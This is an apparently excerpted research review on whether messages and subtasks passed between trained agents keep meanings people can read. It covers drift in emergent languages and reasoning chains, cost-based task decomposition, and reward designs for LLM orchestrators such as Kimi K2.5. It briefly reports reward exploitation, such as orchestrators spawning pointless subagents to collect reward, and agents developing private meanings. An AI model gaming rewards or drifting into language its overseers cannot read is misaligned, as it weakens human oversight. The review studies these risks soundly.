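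The meaning of "swordman" changed more than that of most words. Spearmen were slightly stronger overall, so an executor that misread "swordman" as "spearman" tended to win more often, and training reinforced the mistake. The instructor could have asked for spearmen, and both words would have kept their meanings. But as long as it sometimes asked for swordmen, the reward favoured an executor that misread the word, rather than treating both readings equally.

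### What the remedies keep in place

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that is meant to remove drift after it appears. The method starts with a pretrained agent, the student, and copies it to make a teacher. The teacher trains on the task for a while and then produces messages, which the student learns to imitate for a limited number of steps. The cycle then repeats with a copy of the improved student. Because the student has little time to imitate, it is expected to pick up the regular parts of the teacher's language more easily than its new oddities.

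The first test of seeded iterated learning used a game in which a sender describes objects with five properties, using a fixed dictionary with one word for each value of each property. After pretraining, the sender chose about 65% of the words correctly, and the receiver recovered about 65% of the properties. Ordinary training on the task raised both figures, but the task score ended above the language score, so the receiver was getting some properties right from wrong words. In one case the sender at first preferred the right word but gradually switched to a different one. Seeded iterated learning ended with higher scores than ordinary training on both measures.

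The researchers deliberately made the initial language poor by pretraining on only 10 of the 3,125 possible objects. When they pretrained on more, the agents solved the game in the given language, and it did not drift. As in Jacob and colleagues' model, training is unlikely to change a language that already works for the task.

In the translation game, Lu and colleagues' method raised the German score from 15.7 to 28.3 and kept the English score at its starting value of 29.4. Without any remedy for drift, German reached 27.1 and English lost between 10 and 15 points (the paper's text and its results table disagree). When Lu and colleagues stopped the imitation phases partway through training, English fell sharply while German kept improving, so the method had been holding back the drift without removing its cause.

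An alternative is to keep training on the original human translations alongside the task. With a low weight on the human data, English fell to 19.2. With a high weight it rose to 30.8, but German reached only 24.6. A middle weight did well on both. However, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found in a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, that the English collapsed after about 150,000 steps and that a higher weight only delayed this. The collapse came just as the gradients from the task and from the human data began to point in opposite directions. Using the human data to train the teacher in seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse.

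| Remedy | What it helps to keep | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency reward | Grammar and common phrasing | Which sentence stands for what |
| Image reward | The link between words and visible things | Meanings that a picture doesn't show |
| Imitation phases | The regular patterns of the earlier language | Rare words |
| Several tasks | The executor's initial reading of the messages | Grammar, and any initial misreading |

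A likelihood penalty can do more than preserve grammar if it takes the situation into account. A general language model may give "a punk sits on a rock" a high likelihood because it is good English, but a model conditioned on the French sentence can give "child" a much higher likelihood than "punk". Lazaridou and colleagues used such a penalty to keep their speaker close to the captioning model it started from. People then picked the right picture 69% of the time, compared with 62% without the penalty and 78% with the original captioning model, which had no task training. The best speaker that wrote its own captions kept that model frozen and was trained only to choose among 20 of its captions. With that speaker, people were right 86% of the time.

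These penalties all apply to the agent that writes the message. In MiniRTS, "build a swordman" remained an ordinary instruction while the executor learned to build spearmen in response. Checking the text would not have revealed this, so a remedy also has to keep the agent that reads the message from changing how it interprets it, as task variety does.

### Evidence from large language models

These models were much smaller than modern language models, which have billions of parameters and encode far more about how people use words. The executor in MiniRTS, for example, had 2.4 million parameters. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate semantic drift in the subgoals that one large language model writes for another.

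The closest evidence is about the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained three small models (from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on school mathematics problems. In one set of runs, the models learned to imitate written solutions, and in the other, they were trained with an outcome reward for the final answer. To test how easy the reasoning was to follow, Sullivan and Koller cut it off at different points and asked other language models to guess the trained model's answer without showing them the problem.

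For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than the reasoning from imitation. Their summary scores were −0.24 and −0.17, where negative means reinforcement learning did worse. Qwen's score of 0.02 showed practically no difference. Qwen could already solve most of the problems it would solve after training, and mainly had to learn to stop once it had answered. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a task requires new behaviour, which fits the earlier finding that agents keep a language that already works. However, Qwen was the only one of the three models that needed little new behaviour, and it may differ from the others in other ways that matter.

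Llama and Gemma models that differed only in their random seed also had more trouble following one another's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after imitation. An arbitrary convention would produce this pattern, but so would changes that leave the meaning of every word intact, such as skipping steps or changing format. The paper does include one suggestive example, in which a model confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

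Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach. This doesn't show that a capable model must become unreadable or that its words must change their meaning, because their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. A model that wrote ordinary English and always gave the best answer would have infinite drift on this measure, only because people sometimes give other answers. Their other result, that rewarding only the final answer allows the reasoning to drift without limit, is closer to the underdetermination argument.

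Research on planning comes closer to subgoals. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that announce one way of planning and then proceed in another. The gap between announced and actual planning narrowed substantially when a fixed program passed each task to an executor built for the announced type of plan. Such a gap doesn't establish that the meaning of a plan has drifted, because an agent that fails to follow its plan may still mean exactly what it wrote.

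Jacob and colleagues' test could be adapted to large models by training an orchestrator and its subagents together, then giving the subagents instructions from an orchestrator that had never trained with them. Researchers would also need to check that the new instructions were as good as the original ones, for instance by giving both sets to a subagent that had not been through the joint training. If the subagents were frozen during training, their interpretation of the instructions couldn't drift, but the orchestrator could still learn odd phrasings that happened to get the right response.

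## Costs and reuse as reasons to prefer one decomposition

Hierarchies that earn the same return can differ a lot in how much computation, data and memory they use, and real learners have limited amounts of all three. This is the most general objection to the third step of the underdetermination argument, which assumes that nothing in training besides the reward favours readable decompositions. If one decomposition takes less computation to run or is quicker to learn, a limited learner has a reason to settle on it. If people's own limits also explain how they split tasks, the decomposition that uses fewer resources may be one that people understand.

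Resource use can favor one of several decompositions that earn equal reward only if it affects training. The electricity a manager uses doesn't affect the gradients unless the designer penalizes it in the reward. A shortage of data matters even when the objective has no term for it, because a hierarchy that needs more data than is available won't be learned.

### A fee for every decision

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, start from the idea that choosing an option takes computation, while carrying on with one costs almost nothing. They therefore charge option-critic a fee, the deliberation cost, whenever an option stops and the manager has to choose again. Training maximises

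$$J = Q - \eta D$$

where $Q$ is the expected return, $D$ is the expected number of stops (with later stops counting for less) and $\eta$ is the fee. If an option carries on with probability $\kappa$ at each step, its expected discounted duration is $d = 1/(1 - \gamma\kappa)$, and it pays $\eta/d$ per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an option that stops after every move pays the full fee each time, and one that carries on 90% of the time pays about a ninth of it. In the gradient for the stopping rules, the fee adds $\eta$ to the advantage, just as Bacon and colleagues added their margin of 0.01.

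In the six-move corridor, this fee favours leaving the task undivided, as the penalty of 0.01 per decision did. Without discounting, a fee of 0.1 per subtask gives a hierarchy with $k$ subtasks a return of $1 - 0.1k$, which is highest when $k$ is 1. Hierarchies with the same number of subtasks remain tied, so cutting at the two doorways gives the same return as the nine other ways of making two cuts.

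The effect of the switching penalty was easier to interpret in Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. The options learned to end at every step when there was no penalty, but with one, the agent kept the same option for long stretches and ended it at certain intersections, where it had to pick a direction. Presumably no single option was good enough for the whole game, so switching was sometimes worth the penalty. If that is the reason, the decomposition depends on how much one option can learn to do, and a more capable option might continue through the intersections.

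The score depends heavily on the size of the fee. In the game Hero, it was 2,625 without a fee, 20,100 with a fee of 0.02 that counted only the next stop, and 0 with a fee of 0.005 that also counted future stops. Harutyunyan and colleagues criticise the method for this sensitivity.

Could the agent find the right fee for itself? Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, show why the obvious approach fails. A fee can only lower the total, so an agent that adjusts the fee to raise its total will set it to zero. They tie the fee to the value gap instead:

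$$y(s, \omega) = \max\left\{0,\; Q(s, \omega) - \max_{\omega' \neq \omega} Q(s, \omega')\right\}$$

The penalty for stopping an option is now large when that option is clearly the best and zero when another is just as good. In a pinball game whose target moved halfway through training, agents with this penalty succeeded in 52% of the first ten episodes after the move, compared with 18% for agents with a fixed penalty. But when every option in the corridor has the same value, the penalty is zero, so it can't break the tie that the return leaves.

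*Let it Cook* (2026) ranks the two aims, so it does not need to set a penalty for decisions. Its agents, which learn when to wait, first maximise the task reward and then minimise the number of decisions. In the corridor, an agent following this rule would never give up reward to make fewer decisions, but it would again select the hierarchy with a single subtask.

### What a second task adds

Klissarov and colleagues point out that a programmer with plenty of time and only one program to write might do best to write it in assembly language. Libraries of reusable functions are more useful when there are more programs to write. Subtasks may likewise be more useful when an agent has more tasks to solve.

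Suppose an agent has to learn two tasks of six moves each, and the tasks share their first four moves. Its only cost is learning each distinct move once. If it learns the tasks separately, it has 12 moves to learn. If it has a shared subtask that ends after move $j$, where $j$ is at most 4, it learns those $j$ moves once and the remaining $6 - j$ moves for each task:

$$j + 2(6 - j) = 12 - j$$

The cost is 11 when the subtask has one move and falls to 8 when it has four. The best place to divide the task is therefore the fork, where a person would probably divide it too.

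This result assumes that two tasks can share moves only through a common subtask. A single network that receives the task's name as input might learn the first four moves once and use them for both tasks. Its cost would then also be 8, without dividing either task into subtasks. Reuse therefore favours a hierarchy only when the learner can't share what it has learned in some other way.

The choice of tasks matters as well. If the routes parted after the third move, in the middle of a room, the best cut would be there, at a cost of 9. A doorway after the second move would gain nothing from being a doorway, unless some other task turned off at that point. (A second task can also help words keep their meaning, as in Jacob and colleagues' theorem, but there it works through the learning dynamics.)

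Reuse alone doesn't limit the number of subtasks, since cutting the four shared moves in half still gives a cost of 8. Adding a cost each time the agent runs a subtask breaks that tie, but it also counts against the cut at the fork, because the learning cost is incurred once and the running cost recurs. Suppose each run of a subtask costs $f$, in the same units as learning a move, and the agent performs each task $N$ times. With the cut at the fork, each task has two subtasks and the total cost is $8 + 4fN$. Without any cut, it is $12 + 2fN$. The cut gives a lower total only while $fN$ is less than 2. If $f$ is 0.1, the totals are equal at 20 repetitions of each task, and the undivided version has the lower total after that.

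### The shortest description of many tasks

*Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* turns reuse into a general criterion. It treats a hierarchy as a model of how an agent might behave, and the best solutions to a whole set of tasks as the data. The score is the share of the policies allowed by the hierarchy that would produce those solutions. If producing them takes a series of choices, and choice $i$ has $n_i$ alternatives, the score is

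$$P = \prod_i \frac{1}{n_i}$$

A choice inside a subtask counts only once, however many tasks reuse the subtask. The hierarchy with the highest score also gives the shortest description of the solutions, because writing them down takes $-\log_2 P$ bits. The paper proves that this hierarchy also minimises the geometric mean number of attempts needed to solve a task or subtask by trial and error.

In the fork example, let every move be a choice between two directions, which takes one bit. Without subtasks, the two tasks take 12 bits. A shared subtask that ends at the fork takes 4 bits for its own moves. At the start of each task, the agent chooses among two moves and the subtask, which takes $\log_2 3$ or about 1.6 bits, so 3.2 for both tasks. The last two moves of each task add 4 bits, for a total of 11.2. If the subtask ends one move earlier, the total is 12.2, which is worse than having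 no subtask. Two shared subtasks of two moves each take 14.3 bits, since the agent has to select a subtask four times.

This criterion therefore identifies the fork and rejects unnecessary cuts. It doesn't determine the labels, because selecting a subtask takes the same number of bits whether it is labeled A or B.

The researchers applied the criterion to four connected rooms, with every trip between two cells as a possible task. The best hierarchy divided the building at its doorways. Compared with an agent without subtasks, an agent with subtasks for reaching doorways learned much faster, and one with subtasks for reaching corners learned much more slowly. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, the best hierarchy had three regions, one for each position of the largest disk.

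Sometimes the best hierarchy for the rooms also separated a single cell near the middle of a room. The researchers had used small random numbers to choose among equally short routes, which sometimes sent many trips through the same few cells. They regarded this as a nuisance and selected more representative routes. But a trained agent also settles on particular routes, so it could learn an efficient subgoal that corresponds to nothing in the floor plan.

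### Faster planning and predictable endings

*Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (Jinnai, Abel and colleagues, 2018) measures planning time by the number of rounds a planner needs to compute the value of every state. It looks for the smallest set of options that brings this number below a given limit. If any option is allowed, the answer is one option that follows the best policy for the whole task, so the paper concentrates on point options, which start in one particular state and end in another.

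Finding the best set of point options is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. The proof uses problems like this one. Five places lead to two hubs, with places 1, 2 and 3 next to the first hub and places 3, 4 and 5 next to the second. Each hub is two moves from the goal, so single moves need three rounds to give every place its correct value. An option from a hub to the goal reduces this to two rounds for the places next to that hub. Doing this for all five places with the fewest options means finding the fewest hubs that together serve them all. Here that takes both hubs, but with many overlapping hubs this is the set-cover problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

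Even good approximations are hard to find in general, and Jinnai and colleagues' approximation methods take more computation than solving the original task. A limited learner therefore can't be expected to search for the split that needs the least computation before starting the task. It has to rely on shortcuts, and two learners may take different ones even if any given split would require the same computation from both. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* reports that in simple experiments, the approximate options sped up planning nearly as much as the best ones. But options that speed up planning almost equally can still have different subgoals.

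The termination critic of Harutyunyan and colleagues rewards an option for ending in a predictable place, on the view that abstractions are useful because they compress information. An option that covers the whole corridor and one that always ends in the third cell meet this standard equally well. With a predictable ending, a reader can at least say where the subtask leads, even if that place is an odd choice.

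*Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) replaces predictability with diversity, so that an observer can identify an option from where it started and ended. This discourages a set of options that all run to the goal. But like Kamat and Precup's diversity bonus, it doesn't favour readable options over less readable ones that differ from each other just as much.

### Where people put their subgoals

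*Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* also tested whether people split tasks as its criterion predicts. In one experiment, forty people learned which of a town's ten locations were next to each other, without seeing a map. They then chose where to put a bus stop, which they could ride to from anywhere during later deliveries. After an adjustment for chance, the two locations at the town's bottleneck were the first choice 4.4 times as often as the others. All ten locations had three neighbours and appeared equally often on average in training, so people must have worked out something about the layout.

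To test whether people would do this without the hint of a bus stop, the researchers asked 21 people whether a given location was on the shortest route between two others. Correct answers were faster when the location was at the boundary between the two halves of the town. The earlier experiment, in which ten people picked out the locations on a route, had a similar result. In the Tower of Hanoi, 35 people solved puzzles with two equally short solutions, one that crossed one boundary between regions and one that crossed two. Seventeen people mostly chose the solution with one boundary, and seven mostly chose the other. This preference is consistent with a cost for extra subgoals, but it was far from universal.

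Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, add the time spent on planning to the cost of the route itself. For a planner that takes time $t$ to find a plan $\pi$ from state $s$ to subgoal $z$, the value of choosing that subgoal is

$$R(s, z) = \sum_{\pi, t} P(\pi, t \mid s, z)\,[R(\pi) - t]$$

where $R(\pi)$ is minus the length of the route. The value of a set of subgoals is the best total that the planner can get with it, averaged over all the trips that it may have to make.

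A subgoal can reduce planning. If there are three possible moves at every step and the goal is six moves away, there are $3^6 = 729$ sequences to try. With a subgoal halfway, there are 27 for each half, or 54 in total. For one trip, the midpoint is a better subgoal than a doorway after the second move, which would leave $9 + 81 = 90$ sequences. Doorways become more useful when the same subgoals have to serve many trips, because many routes go through them.

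The researchers compared this model with several others in an experiment on 30 randomly chosen networks of eight locations. They analysed 806 of the 952 people who finished, excluding those who took very inefficient routes. Participants each made 30 longer trips, mixed with short ones that evened out how often they visited each location. They then answered three types of question: which location they would set as a subgoal for a given trip, which location they would visit along the way, and where they would like to be able to teleport. The table shows how much each model improved on random guessing, measured by a likelihood-ratio statistic. Higher numbers in a column mean a better fit.

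| Basis of the prediction | Subgoal | Place along the way | Teleport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Planning time, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Planning time, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Shortest description | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| How often the person had been there | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
| Planning time, random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

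Iterative deepening tries all routes of one move, then all routes of up to two moves, and so on. It needs to store only the current route, while breadth-first search stores every place it has visited. The model with iterative deepening fitted best among those that start from a cost, but betweenness, which counts how often a place lies on shortest routes, fitted even better. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like betweenness as a shortcut to low planning costs, since the two gave similar predictions across 11,117 networks. But computing betweenness exactly requires the shortest routes between all pairs of places, and they don't know how people would estimate it. The shortest-description model's fit may also have suffered because the model divides a network into regions, and the researchers had to decide how to turn those regions into subgoals.

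These are mostly reports of subgoals, and the instructions had suggested that subgoals might be helpful. The reports were modestly linked to actual behaviour. When people had earlier made the same trip and had several shortest routes to choose from, the route they took went through their stated subgoal 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% for random choices among those routes.

### Would an efficient machine make the same cuts?

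Even if people split tasks efficiently, an efficient machine won't necessarily split them the same way. It is most likely to do so in environments with strong bottlenecks. In the towns that earlier studies used, description length, planning time and betweenness largely favour the same locations, so a machine could find them without having exactly the same computational limits as people.

Some evidence from neural networks supports this. *Learning to Decompose* trained neural networks to predict shortest routes on the 30 maps from Correa and colleagues' experiment and 50 larger ones. Equally short routes appeared equally often in training, but the neural networks still came to favour those through places with high betweenness. This happened in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and in an older recurrent design. It also happened on unfamiliar maps when the transformers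 received the map as input. The effect was small but consistent, and strongest early in training.

The result depends on the tasks. In the same paper, networks trained on random walks, or on routes that visit every place once, developed no such preference. One type of network, which could fill in the places on a route in any order, tended to fill in those with high betweenness midway through the process, so its first choices didn't match people's subgoals. None of these networks learned from a reward or handed subtasks to a worker, so the preference concerns routes more than decompositions.

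The inference holds more widely only if the same things are difficult for the machine as for us. Correa and colleagues found that a subgoal at the midpoint reduced the computation needed to plan with iterative deepening and breadth-first search but not with a random walk, which often reached the goal without passing through the subgoal. Different limits can also produce different subgoals. *A space of goals* discusses "aiming off", in which mountaineers in poor visibility deliberately head to one side of their destination so that they know which way to turn when they reach the path or river it lies on. A robot with reliable satellite navigation would not need that subgoal. *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* examines whether people process evidence in stages because they can't follow several streams at once. If that is the reason, a machine that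 can follow many streams would gain little by working in stages too.

The machine would also need a similar mix of tasks. The robot whose first subtask ends beside a blank wall looks inefficient if its only job is to cross the building. But if half of its jobs turn off at that spot, perhaps towards a charging point, the cut saves learning in the same way as the fork. A person who knew about those jobs might then find a name for it. The task mix can thus make a strange decomposition intelligible, provided that the reader knows what it is. (For orchestrators, limits on waiting time can also affect which splits are worthwhile.)

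Finally, the machine would need to represent subtasks in a similar way. Jinnai and colleagues point out that a single option can contain several unrelated behaviours, since its policy may depend on where it starts. Suppose a household robot is penalised for each option it stores. It could store one option for going from the kitchen to the front door and another for going from the attic to the cellar. Or it could store both routes as option 7, which leads to the front door from the kitchen and to the cellar from the attic. As long as the routes don't cross, the robot makes the same moves either way, but storing them as one option incurs one penalty instead of two. No ordinary name covers both trips, and someone who has seen option 7 used only from the kitchen couldn't tell what it does from the attic.

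## What language models are rewarded for when they learn to delegate

An orchestrator is a language model that splits a task and hands out the parts as written subtasks. The best-documented training methods reward it mainly for a good final result, with smaller rewards for things like low cost and valid formatting. Researchers could instead reward the subtask text directly, for instance by grading each subtask for clarity.

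### From a subtask to an update

Suppose a user asks which of three museums opened first. The orchestrator sends each of three subagents a subtask such as "Find the year this museum was founded." The wording is slightly wrong, since a museum may open years after its founding. But the subagents happen to report the opening years, perhaps because web pages display them more prominently, so the orchestrator compares those years and submits the right museum.

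During training, the orchestrator attempts the same question several times. Kimi Team subtract the average reward of these attempts from the reward of each one:

$$A_j = r_j - \bar{r}$$

If one attempt out of four is right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Training applies each attempt's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) that the orchestrator wrote in that attempt. The word "founded" therefore gets the same 0.75 as the name of the museum, although nobody judged whether it was a good word for the subtask. Regardless of what the tokens mean, the update skips those whose probability has already changed too much since the attempt, and a penalty discourages large changes from the previous version of the model.

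Over many attempts, such coincidences tend to cancel. Say the orchestrator writes "founded" with probability $p$ and "opened" otherwise, and the two words lead to a right answer with probabilities $q_f$ and $q_o$. If a parameter $\theta$ sets $p$ through the usual logistic function, the gradient of the expected reward $J$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = p(1-p)(q_f - q_o)$$

If "founded" misleads the subagents, $q_f$ is lower and training makes the word rarer. The outcome reward therefore selects for wording that works on the subagents. If both words work equally well, the gradient is zero, as with the stopping rules in the corridor. A small batch can still favour one word by luck. When each word appears in two attempts and every attempt has a 50% chance of success, there is a 1 in 16 chance that both attempts with "founded" succeed and both with "opened" fail.

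### The reward behind Kimi K2.5

Kimi K2.5 is a model from Moonshot AI. Its orchestrator can search the web itself or delegate the work with two tools. One creates a subagent with a name and a role, and the other sends it a task. The role and the task are both free text, so the format hardly limits their wording.

Kimi Team trains only the orchestrator. The subagents are frozen copies from earlier in training, and their answers count as observations in the orchestrator's training. Kimi Team chose this design because the final answer can be right even if some subagents failed, or wrong even if some did well, so it doesn't show which of them to reinforce.

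Freezing the subagents also rules out most private codes, since a frozen subagent can't learn a new meaning for a word. If the orchestrator wrote "demolished" when it needed the opening year, the subagents would look up demolitions. Kimi Team also start training with small subagents and later switch to larger ones, so phrasing that exploits a quirk of one model may stop working with the next. The orchestrator can still choose among phrasings that get the same response and decide where one subtask ends and another begins.

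The reward has three terms:

$$r_{\text{PARL}} = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

PARL stands for parallel-agent reinforcement learning. The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the final result. The first rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. Kimi Team added it to prevent the orchestrator from settling into doing everything itself, which they call serial collapse and which is much like an option that covers the whole task. This term discourages leaving the task undivided, but it doesn't favour any particular division.

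An orchestrator can also collect this reward by starting many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task, which Kimi Team call spurious parallelism. The remaining term, $r_{\text{finish}}$, counters this by rewarding the share of subtasks that the subagents complete.

This is the closest the reward comes to scoring an individual subtask. It discourages subtasks that are impossible or too large for a subagent to finish, but a useless subtask can be very easy to finish. "Count the letters in the museum's name" would presumably count as completed, and so would both versions of the question about the museum's first year.

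Kimi Team reduce $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so that the orchestrator eventually optimises only the result. They don't give the starting values or the schedule. The two terms can affect which habits the orchestrator acquires, but by the end of training, two divisions of a task that produce equally good results again earn the same reward. The orchestrator could even go back to working alone without losing reward if the results were as good, but Kimi Team report that its use of parallel subagents gradually increased during training.

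### Counting only the slowest subagent

Time puts a further limit on how the orchestrator divides a task. Kimi Team treat an episode as a series of stages, in each of which the orchestrator acts and may start a group of subagents that work at the same time. They limit the episode's critical steps:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\right)$$

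Here $S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, usually one, and $S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}$ is the number that subagent $i$ takes. Only the slowest subagent in each stage counts.

Suppose the orchestrator needs facts from 12 web pages, and each page takes a subagent one step. A single subagent needs 1 + 12 = 13 critical steps, while three subagents with four pages each need 1 + 4 = 5. If one of the three gets ten pages and the others get one each, the count is 1 + 10 = 11. The limit favours an even division. It doesn't discourage pointless work that runs alongside the real work, since a fourth subagent could spend four steps on something irrelevant and the count would still be 5.

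There are 5,775 ways to divide 12 pages into three groups of four. If the pages are about French, Italian and Spanish museums, with four on each country, a person would probably divide them by country, which is only one of the 5,775 divisions. Every division takes 5 critical steps, so the step limit does not favour dividing by country. Doing so may still improve the answers, and therefore increase $r_{\text{perf}}$, for example if a subagent can use what it learned on one page to understand the next.

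The choice of training tasks may contribute more to readable subtasks than either limit does. Kimi Team wrote prompts that call for searching many independent sources, reading long documents or downloading many files. The prompts don't include an instruction to work in parallel, but the tasks are hard to finish within the limits otherwise. When a task consists of a list of documents, "read the third document" is an efficient subtask that a person can also name.

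### How much delegation helped

The trained system did better than the same model working alone. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions, the score rose from 60.6% to 78.4%. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, it rose from 72.7% to 79.0%, and on Kimi Team's own benchmark from 41.6% to 58.3%. The system with subagents reached a given WideSearch score in a third of the time the model needed alone or less, and sometimes in less than a quarter.

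Part of the BrowseComp gain seems to come from managing memory. A single agent can run out of room for the text it has read, whereas each subagent starts with a fresh context and returns only what it found. When Kimi Team let the single agent discard its history when it grew too long, it scored 74.9%, 3.5 points lower than with subagents. Kimi Team also designed the tasks in its own benchmark to benefit from parallel work.

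These comparisons don't test whether the orchestrator chose good divisions. Testing that would require keeping the subagents and the number of steps the same while changing how the orchestrator divides the work. Kimi Team show a word cloud of the roles that the orchestrator gave its subagents, but a readable role is weak evidence of a good division, because the subagent's task may not match it.

Moonshot AI seems to have kept the K2.5 reward for K2.6. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a help page, again describes frozen subagents and a reward for the quality of the result, parallel work and completed subtasks. It uses "serial collapse" to mean that the orchestrator hands everything to one subagent rather than working alone, though the task is undivided in both cases. According to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the K2.6 version still uses PARL and can run up to 300 subagents and 4,000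 steps. Moonshot AI has since published a technical report on a larger model, Kimi K3 (discussed in *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report*, 2026), so it may no longer use the K2.5 reward.

### Format, cost and completeness

Other orchestrators are trained with even simpler rewards. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin et al., 2025) trains a model with 7 billion parameters, the Conductor, to direct much larger ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Conductor writes its whole plan at once, as three lists: the subtasks, the worker for each, and the earlier answers each worker may see. Its reward is 0 if a program can't parse the lists, 0.5 if the lists are valid but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right.

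Once the Conductor has learned the format, the reward for valid lists stops mattering, and the Conductor learns only from whether the answer is right. Training computes each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all four attempts in a group are valid and one is right, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the advantages are about 1.73 for the right attempt and −0.58 for each of the others. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would give the same advantages.

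The Conductor's published subtasks are nevertheless easy to read. For one programming problem, it assigned one worker to develop an efficient algorithm and another to implement it in Python. Factors other than the reward probably explain this readability. The Conductor started as a model trained on human text, and its prompt contained detailed instructions and examples. Training also lasted only 200 updates, which left little time for its language to drift. A penalty for moving away from the starting model can't be the reason, because Nielsen and colleagues didn't use one.

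In further training, they offered the Conductor a random subset of the workers for each question. This somewhat favors instructions that many models can understand, although the Conductor is told which workers are available and can adapt its wording to them. They also trained a version that can choose itself as a worker. In that version, the same weights write and read the plan, so no frozen reader keeps the meaning of the words fixed.

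Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Uno-Orchestra*, add the cost of the workers. If $b$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for an episode is

$$R = b\,[(1-\alpha) + \alpha(1-\hat{c})] + (1-b)\,S$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $S$ is at most 0.10. With their setting of $\alpha = 0.1$, a right answer earns 1 at the lowest cost and 0.9 at the highest. A wrong answer earns at most 0.10, for a plan in a valid format. Each turn can also earn a small bonus or penalty, for example for valid formatting. So the reward can favour a cheap worker over an expensive one, or a direct answer over an unnecessary subtask, but it doesn't check whether the subtask makes sense to a reader.

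Uno-Orchestra restricts labels in two other ways. For each subtask, the orchestrator must choose an operation, such as running code or retrieving a document, from a fixed list. Because a program carries out the operation, the orchestrator can't use "retrieve" to mean "run code". Uno-Orchestra also gives the workers anonymous numbers that change in every episode, so "worker 3" can't acquire a lasting meaning. This resembles the shuffled labels in Other-Play.

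Before reinforcement learning, the orchestrator also imitated 61,201 examples from a stronger model, and a mild penalty later kept it close to a frozen reference model. Cui and colleagues describe the examples they kept as correctly decomposed, but their formula selects them by whether the stronger model's final answer was right. If the stronger model's plans were readable, the orchestrator would learn to write readable plans by imitation, without being rewarded for it.

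*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) rewards an orchestrator for the "completeness" of its plans, alongside performance and cost. The orchestrator proposes a milestone, plans the subtasks needed to reach it, and assigns them to frozen executors. The completeness reward is 1 if the plan contains all the required fields, its subtasks don't depend on each other in a circle, every executor it names exists, and running it produces an outcome. Otherwise it is 0. This reward doesn't measure how clearly the subtasks are specified. A plan with a vague subtask like "deal with the remaining part" can pass, and a plan with clear subtasks fails if it names an executor that isn't available.

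E3-Orch connects the reward more closely to individual decisions. During training, Liu and colleagues go back to a point in an episode, let the orchestrator propose a different milestone or plan, and run the rest again. The performance reward for a decision depends on how many of the continuations succeed. With two continuations, it is 0.5 if neither succeeds, 0.8 if one does and 0.95 if both do. A poor milestone is therefore less likely to get credit for a good decision elsewhere in the episode. But two milestones that lead to success equally often have the same expected performance reward, even if only one of them is readable. In their prompt, Liu and colleagues ask for concrete, independently verifiable milestones, but none of the three rewards measures whether the milestones have these qualities.

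| System | Trained | Frozen | Rewarded | What scores a subtask's content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Orchestrator | Subagents | Final result; creating subagents and completing subtasks, with weights that fall to zero | Nothing beyond completion |
| Conductor | Orchestrator | Workers | Valid format; right answer | Nothing |
| Uno-Orchestra | Orchestrator | Workers | Right answer at low cost; a little for valid format | Nothing |
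| E3-Orch | Orchestrator | Executors | Right answer; low cost; plans that are valid and run | Nothing beyond whether the plan runs |

In other parts of Kimi K2.5's training, Kimi Team use language models as graders of qualities such as helpfulness and instruction following. Such a grader could assess subtasks too, but Kimi Team don't list this among the rewards for delegation.

### How typical these rewards are

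Zhang's survey, which covers work up to May 2026, suggests that these systems are fairly typical in not scoring the content of subtasks. Zhang could classify the reward in 51 of the survey's 84 works. Fifteen of these combine several kinds of reward, ten use one reward shared by the whole team, and only two mainly reward individual steps. Two works give individual messages their own training signal, and only one of those estimates how the result would have changed without a particular message. A subtask is a message from the orchestrator to a subagent, so an estimate of this kind could distinguish a useful subtask from one that just happened to occur in a successful episode.

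Zhang chose the works by hand and warns that the counts don't measure how common each method is in the field. The counts also provide little information about commercial products. Moonshot AI is the only company in the collection that has disclosed training an orchestrator with reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic have described how their coding products use several agents, but not whether they train the agents to coordinate.

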